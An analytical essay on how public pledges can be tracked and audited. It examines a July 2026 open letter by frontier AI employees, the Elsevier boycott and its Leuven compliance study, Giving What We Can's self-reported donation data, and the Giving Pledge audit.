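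The organisers do not say, in the statement or beside it, how they verify employment, how a signer can withdraw, or what happens to an entry when the signer changes jobs. The last omission matters because they present the list as "employees of frontier AI companies", a description that becomes less accurate as signers leave those companies. The organisers could delete people who leave, update their affiliations, or keep each entry as it was at signing. Keeping the original entries would be best for a tracker, provided that each one was dated.

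One episode shows that the organisers edit entries by hand. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a post by an OpenAI employee who is well known online under a pseudonym. The employee wrote, perhaps half in jest, that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler. A few other entries on the launch-day list are just a single name. So a stranger could not confidently match some of the 867 "named" signers to a person, and an auditor would have to class them as unknown.

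### A list that anyone can copy

The letter's organisers don't control the copy on GitHub, though it seems friendly, since its introduction directs readers to the official site to sign. The copy lists names, employers and often job titles in a form that anyone can search, save and compare with other records. If a signer withdraws, the organisers can remove her name from their site, but the copy still shows that she signed.

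Withdrawing may make a named signer more conspicuous. Anyone who compares the launch-day copy with a later version of the official list can see which names are gone, and a short list of people who left invites more questions than a list of 867 people who signed. When an anonymous signer withdraws, the number of anonymous entries falls by one, and the next anonymous signature hides the change.

Third parties have copied other letters too. Somebody printed the "Right to Warn" web page on the afternoon after its launch, and the printout is on the server of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Signers should assume that their names are permanent from the day they appear, whatever the organisers promise about removal. Telling people this before they sign would be more honest than offering withdrawal as though it restored their privacy.

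Copies of the official list are useful to a tracker, and uncomfortable for signers, because they preserve withdrawals that the list itself may hide. Public lists also let outsiders analyze the signatures quickly. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduced, divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of its employees he found on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind lab. These are rough estimates, since he counted signatures by searching the page for company names and may have counted some people twice because their comments repeat their employer's name.

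### What a registry of the July letter could record

The July signers promised nothing about their own conduct. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they also did not ask any company to slow down now. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta could each order a larger training run tomorrow without breaking anything they signed. A registry of these signers could therefore record only whether they still work for the same company and whether their views have changed. Someone who tracks the US government would have to follow up on the request itself.

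Departures are the easier of the two to record. Signers' names and employers are public, and many people post their jobs online, so one person spending five minutes on each could look up all 867 named signers in under two weeks. At least two people on the launch-day list had left the company listed beside their name by October 2026. But a departure alone means very little, because AI researchers change jobs often, and a signer may leave in protest, for more money or because the company dismissed her. To learn anything from the numbers, a researcher would have to compare signers with similar colleagues who did not sign. Even if signers left faster, she would need to find out whether they had been forced out or had lost faith in the company.

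Changes of view are harder to track. A news search in October 2026 found no signer of the July letter who had publicly renounced it or withdrawn their signature. This is weak evidence that no signer changed their mind, because an ordinary employee who quietly asks the organisers to remove her name is unlikely to make the news.

Trackers also have little baseline for judging whether signers' views have changed. Only 70 of the 1,134 launch-day signers, about 6%, left a public comment, and the comments conflict. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google signer thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. An OpenAI signer wrote that the world "must coordinate to slow down the race". If both said in 2028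 that a slowdown would be a mistake, the OpenAI signer would have changed position, but the Google signer might not have. If any of the 94% who left no comment said the same, a tracker couldn't tell whether they had changed their minds.

The broad wording was deliberate. Thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, thinks it was right to leave the danger vague so that people with different views of it could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, objected that "address emerging risks" could mean today's security breaches to the public and the end of humanity to the signers. The vagueness also makes follow-up harder, because a signer could truthfully say she still supports the letter after abandoning every belief that led her to sign it.

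A better follow-up would first ask only about the letter's request, in its original wording, and then ask separately about slowing down now and about the danger the signer has in mind. It would also need to be confidential. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, former OpenAI safety employees, put the number of OpenAI signers at 394 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and wrote that the way their own dismissals were communicated had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Some of those colleagues might tell a researcher in private that they had changed their minds, or that they now wanted to go further than the letter, but few would want that answer published beside their name and employer.

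## A researchers' boycott whose signers were followed up

Unlike the signers of the July letter, the academics who joined a 2012 boycott of the publisher Elsevier made a promise about their own work. Their pledge, known as the Cost of Knowledge, is unusual because someone later checked whether the signers had kept it. Four years after the boycott began, three researchers at the University of Leuven looked up about 1,000 of the signers.

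### Three promises on one form

The boycott grew out of a blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who said he had quietly avoided Elsevier for years and suggested a website where other researchers could publicly pledge to do the same. *Mathematicians Take a Stand* (Arnold and Cohn, 2012) reports that Tyler Neylon built the site within days and that more than 2,000 people signed in its first week. Signers objected to Elsevier's prices, to contracts that made libraries buy journals in large bundles, and to the company's support for a bill that would have ended free public access to research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

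Each signer chose which of three things to give up: publishing in Elsevier's journals, refereeing for them (assessing other researchers' submissions), or doing editorial work for them. The public list showed each signer's choice beside their name.

Some of the three promises are much easier to check than others. Journals print the names of their authors and usually of their editors, but referees normally work anonymously, so hardly anyone outside the company could catch a signer who went on refereeing. In *Banning Elsevier*, Baez (2012) urged readers to promise at least not to referee, because activism rarely takes so little work. The biologist Michael Eisen (2012) disagreed in *Time to Overcome Our Fears and Kill Subscription Journals*, arguing that nobody sees turning down a review as a big sacrifice and that publishers would just find another referee, but can't do without papers. So the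 promise not to publish, which was the easiest to check, was probably also the biggest sacrifice for signers.

Some signers left out the promise not to publish with Elsevier. *The Cost of Knowledge* (inSCIght, 2012), written by a young scientist without tenure who worried about giving up prominent journals, promised only not to referee or edit. Cameron Neylon commented on the post that he could not in good faith promise to stop publishing with Elsevier, because he worked with many other people and only occasionally had the final say over where a paper went. A tracker that held every signer to all three promises would have treated both of them unfairly.

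The site was a fairly basic registry at first. In *The Cost of Knowledge* (adeelk, 2012), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, someone asked what would happen if he signed as Stephen Hawking. The site's creator replied that he had just added email verification and planned to check addresses against names and universities while the list was still short enough to do so.

### What the Leuven researchers counted

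Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked only the promise not to publish, which over 80% of the nearly 16,000 signers at the time had made. Because the search was slow, they limited it to chemistry and psychology, which had about 500 such signers each.

Neylon told them when each person had signed. Heyman then compiled each signer's publications by hand from Google Scholar, ResearchGate, LinkedIn, Elsevier's database ScienceDirect, and lab and personal websites. Recent Elsevier articles usually state when the journal received the manuscript. The researchers compared this date with the date of signing, so a paper already under review when its author signed did not count as a breach. They ignored conference abstracts and proceedings.

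| Result of the search | Share of sampled signers |
|---|---|
| Researchers could not identify the person | 21% |
| Person had published nothing since signing | 19% |
| Person had published with Elsevier since signing | 23% |
| Person had published since signing, but only elsewhere | 37% |

Chemists broke the promise more often than psychologists, at 29% against 17%.

The study is best known for another figure, the 38% of signers with any publications who had published with Elsevier, or 23 / (23 + 37).

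### Why 38% is not the share of signers who broke the pledge

In the sample, 23% of signers had published with Elsevier and 21% could not be identified. The share of all signers who broke the promise is therefore between 23%, if none of the unidentified signers did, and 44%, if all of them did. These figures count signers who had published nothing as having kept the promise.

The true rate is probably nearer the bottom of that range. If the missing signers behaved like the ones Heyman found, about 29% of all signers broke the promise (23 / 79). That may be a little high, because people who have left research are harder to find and less likely to have published.

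The 38% instead measures how often signers who were still publishing went back to Elsevier. It leaves out the 19% who had no occasion to break the promise. It also leaves out the people the researchers couldn't identify, which makes this figure uncertain too. If all 21 of those people had published only elsewhere, it would fall to 28% (23 / 81), and if all 21 had published with Elsevier, it would rise to 54% (44 / 81).

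The share of all signers who broke the pledge is therefore between 23% and 44%. The 38% figure covers only publishing signers, and is more useful for judging how well such a promise holds once it starts to get in the way of a career. It would apply to all signers only if 15 of the 21 missing signers in every 100 had also broken the pledge, and the study gives no evidence of that.

Heyman and colleagues also estimate the size of the active boycott. They count only the 37% who were clearly publishing elsewhere and apply that share to all signers, which gives about 5,000 researchers. The estimate is rough because the two fields they checked differ by 12 percentage points and neither is mathematics, where the boycott started.

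### Errors in both directions

The count of breaches may look worse than it should, mainly because scientists often do not choose where their papers appear. In chemistry and psychology the first or last author usually decides, and signers were neither in 65% of cases in chemistry and 46% in psychology. It is unclear from the study whether these percentages count papers or people. If they count people, excusing every signer who was only a middle author lowers the share who broke the promise to about 10% in chemistry and 9% in psychology. The difference between the fields then almost disappears, so chemists may have had less say over where their papers went.

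A middle author can still refuse to have her name on a paper. Cameron Neylon considered asking colleagues to leave his name off when he disliked their choice of journal, but thought this raised ethical problems of its own. A few signers noted when they signed that they might not always get to choose the journal, so it would be unfair to say they broke their word.

Other signers may not have known they were dealing with Elsevier. Cell and Neuron belonged to Cell Press, an independent publisher, before it became part of Elsevier, and they don't look like typical Elsevier journals. Some signers published in Elsevier journals that are free to read, such as Sleep Science, and could argue that they had not been protesting against such journals.

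The count also misses breaches, including any papers that Elsevier had rejected or was still considering. Where an article gave no submission date, the researchers assumed the signer had kept her promise, although it was often fairly obvious that she had not. Sign-up times for the earliest signers were missing, so the researchers gave them all the same date, later than any of them had signed, and did not count papers submitted in between. The study covers at most four years of a pledge that has no end date.

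Heyman and colleagues conclude from the first set of problems that 38% is too pessimistic, but do not say whether the second set outweighs the first. In the first set, a signer who had little say over the journal still published with Elsevier, so her excuse affects how harshly to judge her, not whether she broke the promise. In the second set, rejected papers and missing dates hide breaches that did happen. If the promise is read literally, 23% is therefore close to a true minimum, apart from the few signers who had hedged.

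To get some idea of whether the pledge changed behaviour, the researchers could have counted how often the signers had published with Elsevier in the four years before signing. If the share had been about 23% then too, the pledge probably changed little.

### Other assessments of the boycott

Most other assessments counted signatures or looked at what Elsevier had done. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber wrote a small program that recorded the number of signatures every day from 11 February 2012. Shieber (2012), in *The Cost of Knowledge boycott trajectory*, found that several hundred people a day signed early on and about a hundred a day some weeks later, with surges that he attributed to press coverage. The total passed 10,000 on 23 April. This took very little effort but measured only the pledge's popularity. If the program had also saved the names, it would have given an approximate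 sign-up date for everyone who joined after it started.

Bishop's *Cost of Knowledge update, Elsevier boycott one year on* (2013) reproduces a joint statement by 24 leading signers. They welcomed Elsevier's decisions to drop its support for the bill, open many journals' back issues and make some small price cuts, but complained that it still bundled journals and kept prices secret. They said they would continue their boycott but did not discuss whether other signers were still boycotting.

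The statement happens to work as a small re-affirmation. A year earlier, 34 mathematicians had signed a statement of purpose for the boycott, published with their names in *The Cost of Knowledge* (Baez, 2012). Of those 34, 23 also signed the later one. The other 11 may have changed their minds, missed an email or been on holiday, but the lists don't show which.

*Evaluating the Cost of Knowledge 6 years on*, a post on the code-hosting site GitLab, is more pessimistic. It blames a lack of planning for wasting the early momentum and says, without giving a count, that some well-meaning people did not follow through. Its claim that the boycott site collected almost all of its 18,000 signatures within a few weeks can't be right, because Shieber's record shows only about 10,000 after three months. It also points out, as the Leuven study could not, that many editors who wanted reform kept their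 promise by resigning, which left the journals to people who cared less about it. A tracker would record that those editors kept their promise, even though their resignations may have made reform harder.

An older boycott suggests that the Elsevier signers may not have done badly. In 2000 and 2001, nearly 34,000 scientists signed an open letter by the Public Library of Science, then a campaign for free access to research. They promised to publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only journals that released their research for free distribution within six months, according to Poynder (2012) in *OA Interviews*. Few journals agreed.

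The promise took effect in September 2001. On 31 August, the organisers wrote to the signers, restated it and named journals that met the condition. But Public Library of Science (2001) also conceded that there were too few such journals for everybody's work, and suggested that signers make "every effort" and otherwise pick the journal that came closest. The organisers could reach their signers, which many organisers of AI letters can't, and they used this to loosen the pledge the day before it began. An auditor could have checked the original promise against a list of approved journals, but not whether a signer had made every effort.

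Eisen, who helped to organise the letter, wrote a decade later that most signers had not kept their promise. He and a colleague spent much of a year trying to persuade and embarrass them, and kept hearing that they or their students needed a paper in a famous journal to get a job or a grant. His account is first-hand, but nobody counted how many signers broke the promise, and he was writing to urge people to keep to the new boycott. He predicted that the Elsevier signers would have no excuse, because good free journals now existed. The Leuven study suggests that better alternatives were not enough to make a sizeable minority keep their promise.

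### Could anyone check an AI pledge the same way?

The Leuven study was possible because any breach of the promise would appear in the journals, Neylon had recorded when people signed, and the signers had given their names, institutions and fields. Even so, the researchers couldn't identify a fifth of the people, and far fewer could be identified from a list that shows only names. Apart from Neylon's dates, the researchers needed no cooperation from anyone in charge of the boycott. Arnold and Cohn wrote that "No individual or group is in charge" of it, and the AI pledges are no worse off in that respect.

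The closest match is a boycott by AI researchers over publishing, not safety. In spring 2018, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University posted a statement whose signers said they would not submit to, review for or edit Nature Machine Intelligence, a journal that Springer Nature planned to launch in January 2019. Asian Scientist gives 28 April as the day it went online, and Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*, quotes a report in Science that about 3,000 people had signed by 15 May. They all signed months before the first issue, so an auditor would hardly need individual dates and could compare the list with the names of the journal's authors, allowing only for papers submitted before their authors signed. The promise was also easy to keep, because the leading machine learning conferences already published papers without charging authors or readers.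 High compliance would therefore be weak evidence that AI researchers keep more demanding promises.

The 2018 weapons pledge has named signers, but keeping it doesn't involve a public act that an auditor could check. Its early signers came from 90 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018), so an auditor would also have to deal with very uneven public records.

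Among the safety pledges, the protein designers' promise about DNA suppliers is the closest to this boycott, but it would be hard to check because papers rarely say when the lab ordered its DNA. A journal may print the date it received a manuscript, but a paper submitted in late 2024 could easily rely on DNA ordered before the commitments existed. An auditor could give signers the benefit of the doubt on early papers, as the Leuven researchers did, but she would then learn very little from the first year or so of the record.

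## Giving What We Can: a lifelong pledge followed by self-report

Anyone tracking a promise to give to charity has to rely mainly on what the givers report, because someone who stops giving usually leaves no public trace, unlike a researcher who breaks a promise not to publish in a journal. Giving What We Can, a charity whose first members pledged in 2009, has collected such reports for years and published what they show, including results that reflect poorly on it.

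### The pledge and the voluntary log

Giving What We Can's main promise, the 10% Pledge, commits members to give at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities until they retire. (It is separate from the Giving Pledge, which billionaires sign.) The 10% Pledge specifies an act, an amount and an end point, which is more than most AI pledges do. But both gifts and income are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a member has kept the pledge. A gift of $3,000, for example, is enough for someone earning $30,000 but not for someone earning $60,000.

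The organisation's website shows the number of members and has a public page about them. Members' donations are recorded in a separate database, which Whitfield (2025) used in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* to work out how many members were still giving. The organisation can directly confirm donations made through its own platform. Members enter the rest on a personal dashboard, and these entries are purely self-reported. The organisation strongly encourages members to log their donations but doesn't require it.

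Whitfield left members who had resigned out of his estimates, which probably makes the figures for older members look a little better than they should. For example, if 100 people sign, 10 resign and 27 of the remaining 90 log a donation, the share who log one is 30% of current members but 27% of everyone who signed.

People who stop logging their donations remain members. In Whitfield's table for 2023, which leaves out the largest donors, 5,274 of the 8,111 members (65%) logged no donations that year but still counted as active.

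### How the share who log falls with time

Whitfield pooled members who had joined between 2013 and 2023 and fitted a curve to the share who logged any donation in each year of their pledge:

*P*(*t*) = *c* + (*y*₀ − *c*) × (1 − *r*)^*t*

*t* is the number of years since pledging, starting at 0. The starting share *y*₀ is 59.4%, so about four members in ten log nothing even in their first year. The floor *c* is 27.8%, and *r*, the rate at which the part above the floor shrinks each year, is 48%. The formula gives the shares in the second column below.

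| Year of pledge | Share logging, on Whitfield's curve | Fall from the year before | Share if the fall were steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | – | 59.4% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 26% | 50.1% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 18% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 32.2% | 11% | 35.7% |
| 5 | 30.1% | 7% | 30.1% |
| 6 | 29.0% | 4% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 27.9% | under 1% | 12.9% |

The last column is calculated from only the first and fifth years, assuming a constant rate of decline between them. The share falls from 59.4% to 30.1% over four years, and (30.1 / 59.4)^(1/4) is about 0.84, which is a fall of about 16% a year. This average is correct for the four years together but a poor guide to any one of them, because most members who stop logging do so early and the losses then slow sharply.

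The difference matters most in later years, which nobody has yet observed. Whitfield assumed a 35-year giving period. On his curve, the average member logs donations in about 10.4 of those years, or roughly $88,000 at $8,491 a year. If the share kept falling by 16% a year, the average member would log donations in 3.8 years and give about $32,000. Nearly two thirds of the estimated value of a pledge depends on the share levelling off at the floor.

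Whitfield's curve fits ten years of data well, but he warns that the share of members logging donations could drop again later. Jeff, a reader who had charted the figures from the previous evaluation, doubted that they showed a floor. He found that in recent, larger intakes the share was still falling by perhaps 5% a year as it approached 30%.

Some logged donations may also never have been made. Members can log a recurring gift, and until recently the system kept recording it until they cancelled the entry, even if they had stopped giving. About 20% of the pledge donations in the 2023–2024 estimates came from recurring entries. Whitfield's very preliminary analysis suggests that removing unconfirmed entries could lower logged lifetime giving by 20% or more. He expects a higher estimate of unlogged giving to offset part of that reduction.

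### Why two evaluations disagreed about the trend

The previous evaluation, covering 2020–2022, was much more positive. Giving What We Can reported that the average member's yearly donations seemed to rise with time since pledging, and called this one of its most surprising findings. The share of members who logged donations was already falling, to around 30%, but those who kept logging gave more each year, which more than made up for those who stopped.

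Average recorded giving per member can stay the same even when the number of members reporting falls by half. In a hypothetical group of 100 members, 60 log an average of $6,000 in the first year, which is $3,600 per member if the others count as zero. In the fifth year only 30 log anything, but they average $12,000, so the figure per member is still $3,600.

Whitfield looked separately at the share of members who log donations and the amount each of them logs. He found that people who joined between 2009 and 2012 had increased their giving over time but were unlike later members, so he left them out of the trend. Members who joined between 2020 and 2023 gave almost the same amount each year. Because their giving did not grow to offset the members who stopped logging, the average per member fell. In an invented group of 100 members, for example, if only 30 log $6,000 each, the average falls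 to $1,800 per member. His estimate of what a new member would log over a lifetime dropped from about $136,000 to $88,000 in 2024 dollars.

He attributes the change mainly to new data and a better method, and doesn't think newer pledges are worth less. That seems fair, but the earlier result was also fragile because a few members give much of the money. In 2023, 182 of the 8,111 members (about 2%) each logged more than $25,000, and together they accounted for 46% of the money logged. Changes in a few salaries can therefore move the average even if the other members' giving stays the same.

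Most AI pledges concern conduct, and an average would be even more misleading for these. An engineer who turns down two weapons jobs doesn't make up for a colleague who accepts one, the way a generous donor can make up for someone who stops giving. Trackers of such pledges should report the share of signers who keep them.

Giving What We Can's newest evaluation, the *2025 Impact evaluation*, published by June 2026, concludes that members drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated and that those who stay give more over time. The first finding suggests that Whitfield's figure of 30% after five years may be too high. The second partly restores the 2020–2022 result. Faster dropout lowers the average, while increased giving by those who stay raises it.

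### Does silence mean that a member has stopped giving?

A member can keep the pledge for decades without logging any donations, so 30% is not the share who keep it. Whitfield says that many of the organisation's most engaged members do not log their donations. Others have presumably stopped giving and would rather not say so. His attempt to find out how many of the members who don't log donations belong to each group shows how hard it is to learn about people who don't answer.

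He first surveyed a sample of members that included 475 who had logged nothing in 2023. About 10% of them replied, compared with 37% of the rest of the sample. Of the 48 who replied, 20 said they had given nothing to highly effective charities that year and 28 said they had given something. If those answers were typical, most members who logged nothing had donated.

Whitfield thought this implausible. He calculated that the silent group would have given almost $25 million in 2023, more than the $23.6 million recorded by members who did log their giving. His calculation seems to assume that every silent member gave as much as the average donor. Including the 20 who gave nothing in the average lowers the estimate to about $15 million, which is still a lot of money to go unnoticed.

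Whitfield followed up with 50 of the silent members who had ignored the first survey, emailing all of them and also messaging 25 on LinkedIn. The six who gave a figure all said they had given nothing to highly effective charities in 2023. Whitfield left out two more who said they had donated but gave no amount. In the first survey, 20 out of 48 had given nothing. The difference was statistically significant, which suggests that silent members who had given were much more likely to answer the first survey.

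If the six are typical of everyone who ignored the first survey, only about 5% of silent members gave in 2023. Adding them to the 35% who logged a donation gives 35% + (5% × 65%), or about 38%, and Whitfield rounds this to 40% of all members. (A few lines later he writes that 40% may not be donating, which reverses his own figure.)

Whitfield says he has little confidence in a result based on so few people. If the two vague replies he excluded were counted as donations, two of the eight members who answered would have given. Applying that rate to everyone who ignored the first survey raises the estimated share of members who gave in 2023 from about 38% to about 53%.

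The evidence still favours the view that members who don't report their donations gave less than those who do. Members who have kept a promise have good reason to report it, and those who had to be chased were less likely to have given. Whitfield also estimates that members' real donations were only 14% above what they logged. If silent members had given as much as the others, the real total would be nearly three times the logged one. But his estimate isn't independent confirmation, because it depends partly on his assumption that errors in both directions cancel out among people who didn't reply.

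Members who gave nothing in 2023 also did not necessarily break the pledge. Most people who answered the follow-up said they intended to give in future or had no income, and a pledge to give a tenth of income requires nothing from someone with no income. The question covered only donations to highly effective charities, so a member who gave a tenth of her salary to a local hospice would have had to answer zero, though she may have kept the pledge, depending on how strictly one reads it.

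Logging a donation doesn't prove that a member kept the pledge either. Of the 2,837 members in Whitfield's table who logged something in 2023, 1,726 logged $5,000 or less. They averaged about $1,700, which is a tenth of a $17,000 income. Some were probably students or had low incomes, and others may have logged only part of what they gave, but some must have fallen well short of 10%. The 35% therefore includes everyone who logged a donation, whether or not it reached 10% of their income.

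Members who do reply may also misremember. Rosenbaum's 2009 study of American teenagers who had taken virginity pledges used a national survey that questioned the same people several years apart. Five years after pledging, 82% denied ever having done so, which could be detected only because their earlier answers were on file. A teenager's pledge about sex differs greatly from an adult's pledge about money, and embarrassment may explain some of the denials. Still, a tracker that kept no dated record and simply asked people whether they had ever signed could miss most of those who had lapsed.

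Giving What We Can records when each pledge began and the donations members log. In its surveys, it showed members the amount they had logged and asked them to confirm or correct it, which is easier to do accurately than recalling what they gave two years ago.

### The dispute over the member count

In 2025 Giving What We Can's website described a community of "9,840 lifetime members pledging ≥10% of their income", plus 1,117 people on temporary pledges. Vasco Grilo called this somewhat misleading in a comment on the organisation's Effective Altruism Forum post summarising the evaluation. He suspected that many readers would think nearly all these people were giving a tenth of their income, while perhaps only a third had logged any donation in 2024.

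He had raised the matter privately in April 2024. In data from February 2023, he had found that 35% of members had never logged a donation. The figure was almost the same when he left out recent joiners, who might have been slow to log their donations. He suggested a plainer wording, that 9,840 people "have pledged" to give at least 10%, and thought the organisation should also publish the number who, on decent evidence, were keeping the pledge.

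Whitfield replied that the sentence was accurate because it gave only the number of people who had taken the pledge, not how many logged donations or kept their promise. The organisation had no reliable estimate of how many had kept it. He also saw no reason to think the typical reader would assume that 90% of members were giving, as Grilo had supposed for the sake of argument.

Whitfield is right that Grilo had no evidence about what readers believe, and a survey of website visitors could have settled the question. But Grilo has the better argument about the wording, because "members pledging" can describe people who signed once or people who are still giving. His version removes the ambiguity, and its only drawback is that it may be less persuasive. The lack of a reliable estimate is not a great obstacle either, because the organisation could print, next to the total, the share of members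 who logged a donation last year and explain that logging is voluntary.

Even so, few organisers of AI pledges have been as open as Giving What We Can. It published the low figures itself, in a report that took its team four months, and included them in the summary, where donors would see them.

### Trial Pledges

People who don't want to commit until retirement can take a Trial Pledge, which lasts for a limited period and may be for a different percentage. Some members take several in a row and raise the percentage each time. The organisation recorded 1,259 new Trial Pledges in 2023 and 2024.

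A temporary pledge is easier to evaluate than a lifelong one. Whitfield could average the donations logged during completed Trial Pledges, about $2,200 per pledge, without guessing what people would do decades later. He calls this part of his estimate far more robust than the figures for the 10% Pledge. People have no obligation to keep giving after a Trial Pledge ends, so evaluators don't need to interpret a lack of reports after that point.

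When a Trial Pledge ends, members decide what to do next. For about 10% of the Trial Pledges that began between 2014 and 2023, the person held a 10% Pledge when Whitfield checked. The share was 7.2% when counting only people who had taken the 10% Pledge within a year of their latest trial ending. These figures slightly understate the share of people who went on to the 10% Pledge, because someone who took three Trial Pledges and then the 10% Pledge counts as one success out of three.

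The 10% estimate is the share of people who moved from a six-month promise to one that lasts until retirement, which is a much bigger step than signing for another six months. It doesn't show how many people renewed for six months. The Trial Pledge also may not have caused the 10% Pledges that followed it. Grilo pointed out that many of these people might have taken the longer pledge anyway, only slightly later, and Whitfield agreed that the causal effect was hard to determine.

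Whitfield also mentioned some evidence that people who begin with a Trial Pledge are more likely to keep giving after they take the 10% Pledge. If this holds up, it would support starting with short promises. But people who found giving hard during the trial mostly won't have taken the 10% Pledge, so better retention could mean that the trial filtered them out. That filtering would still be useful to an organiser who wants a list of people who will keep their word.

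### Annual confirmation and the missing test of reminders

During the 2023–2024 evaluation, Giving What We Can began counting recurring donations that members enter themselves only if the member had confirmed them within the past 12 months. Unconfirmed donations drop out of the figures, even if the member is still giving. The rule requires members to re-affirm these donations but not the pledge itself.

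The change should make the database more accurate, but it can't show whether being asked each year helps people keep giving. To learn that, the organisation would have to ask some members and not others. Whitfield's evaluation contains no such comparison. He attributes about a third of a pledge's value ($5,000 of $15,000) to the support members get after signing, but calls that split an informed, subjective judgement.

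Giving What We Can is large enough to test whether yearly reminders increase reporting, though it could detect only a large effect quickly. About 900 people took the 10% Pledge in 2024. The organisation could have sent yearly reminders to a random half of them and none to the rest. Based on Whitfield's curve, about 44% of those without reminders would log a donation in their second year. With 450 people in each group, the test would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if reminders raised that share by at least nine percentage points. Pooling three years of new members would lower the threshold to about five points.

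Choosing what to measure would be harder. A reminder to log donations will probably increase logging even if nobody gives more. Counting only gifts made through the organisation's own platform could also mislead, because a reminder might prompt people to move donations there that they would have made elsewhere. The organisation would do better to ask a random sample from both groups for receipts, and to follow up with non-respondents as persistently as Whitfield did with his 50.

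## The Giving Pledge: named signers audited from outside

Giving What We Can has to ask its members what they gave, but billionaires are prominent enough that others can estimate their giving without their help. In 2025, outside researchers did this for signers of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or at death.

### A public list that nobody monitors

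Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in August 2010 with 40 American signers. The organisers publish each signer's name and, if the signer writes one, a letter explaining the decision. The pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the commitment as moral, not legal. Gifts to a signer's own foundation count, as do gifts to donor-advised funds, which hold a donor's money until the donor recommends where it should go. Political donations don't count.

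The organisers also write that the pledge is "not an oversight organization". In 2019 The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has the Giving Pledge Changed Giving?* reported that the Gates Foundation employed seven people to help signers but had never formally evaluated the pledge. One reason may be that officials did not want to seem like nags, a long-standing worry according to Theodore Schleifer's March 2026 article in The New York Times, which kmaherali reposted in the forum thread *PRIVATE PHILANTHROPY*.

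### How the auditors scored living signers

The audit came from the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) counted 256 signers, 194 of them American, treating each couple or family as one signer. They concentrated on the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, because the press had had 15 years to report on their gifts. They gathered data on gifts from foundations' tax returns, news reports and donors' own announcements, and used Forbes' wealth estimates from one day in April 2025.

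For each living signer they calculated

share given = *G* / (*G* + *W*)

where *G* is everything the signer has given to charity and *W* is the signer's current net worth. They add the gifts back to the wealth because a signer who had given nothing would now be richer by at least that amount.

Of the 32 signers from 2010 who are alive and still billionaires, only one couple has given away more than half of their wealth. John Arnold, a former energy trader, and his wife Laura have given an estimated $4.76 billion, mostly to their own foundation, and have $2.93 billion left. Their share is 4.76 / (4.76 + 2.93), or 62%. They would fall below half only if they were worth more than $4.76 billion, so the result could hold despite a fairly large error in the wealth estimate. But Forbes puts their giving at just over 40%, possibly because it leaves out money that a foundation holds but has not yet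 paid out.

The same formula gives much lower results for most of the other signers profiled in the audit.

| Signer | Given ($bn) | Current wealth ($bn) | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura and John Arnold | 4.76 | 2.93 | 62% |
| MacKenzie Scott (signed in 2019) | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| George Lucas and Mellody Hobson | 3.6 | 4.7 | 43% |
| Warren Buffett | 55 | 162 | 25% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | 9.8 | 173 | 5% |
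| Larry Ellison | 1 | 162 | 0.6% |

The formula partly measures how a signer's investments have performed. Zuckerberg and Chan's wealth rose from $173 billion to $243 billion between March and July 2025, which by itself lowers their share from 5.4% to 3.9%.

The auditors' method also gives early donors low scores. Suppose someone worth $2 billion in 2010 gave half away at once, and the other half grew fourfold, roughly as the 32 signers' combined wealth did. She would have given $1 billion and have $4 billion left, for a score of 20%. If her gift were valued as though it had grown at the same rate, she would score 50%. The method is still defensible, because the pledge doesn't specify whether "wealth" means wealth at signing or at death, and she could give away the $4 billion too.

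Leaving former billionaires out of the calculation is harder to defend, because some of them are among the signers most likely to have kept the promise. Eleven of the 43 living signers from 2010 are no longer billionaires, and Collins and colleagues think that seven of them lost that status at least partly because they gave so much away. David and Barbara Green, the founders of the retailer Hobby Lobby, were once worth $13.7 billion and gave away ownership of the company. On those figures, they have given far more than half. But some of the seven started only slightly above a billion dollars and may have given much less than half, so the number who have fulfilled the pledge is unclear.

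### A promise that falls due at death

The other 31 living billionaires have not broken the pledge, because they may still fulfill it in their wills. Tom Tierney, who advises wealthy donors and sits on the Gates Foundation's board, told Schleifer that most of the signers he knows plan to keep the bulk of their fortunes until death and give it away then. The auditors' conclusion that the vast majority are "not on track" is therefore a prediction, since the pledge sets no schedule for giving. It may well be right about Ellison, who would have to give away about $80 billion more.

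Nonprofit Quarterly points out that this long horizon makes it easy to put off giving and leaves signers plenty of time to change their minds or find arrangements that keep assets in the family. It also means that by the time an auditor can give a verdict, the signer can no longer correct a mistake or reply to the verdict.

A Giving Pledge signer can keep his promise early but can't break it while he is alive. A boycott, such as a promise never to work on autonomous weapons, has the reverse problem, since the signer can break it on any day but nobody can be sure she has kept it until her career is over. An AI researcher's promise to "spend part of my career on safety" would be like the Giving Pledge, because a tracker couldn't record a breach until she retired. Promising to spend at least two of the next ten years on safety would solve most of this problem.

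### The signers who have died

By the time of the audit, 22 American signers, counting couples as one, had died with no surviving co-signer. They are the only signers whose deadline for keeping the pledge has clearly passed. The auditors judge that eight of the 22 (36%) gave away at least half of their wealth.

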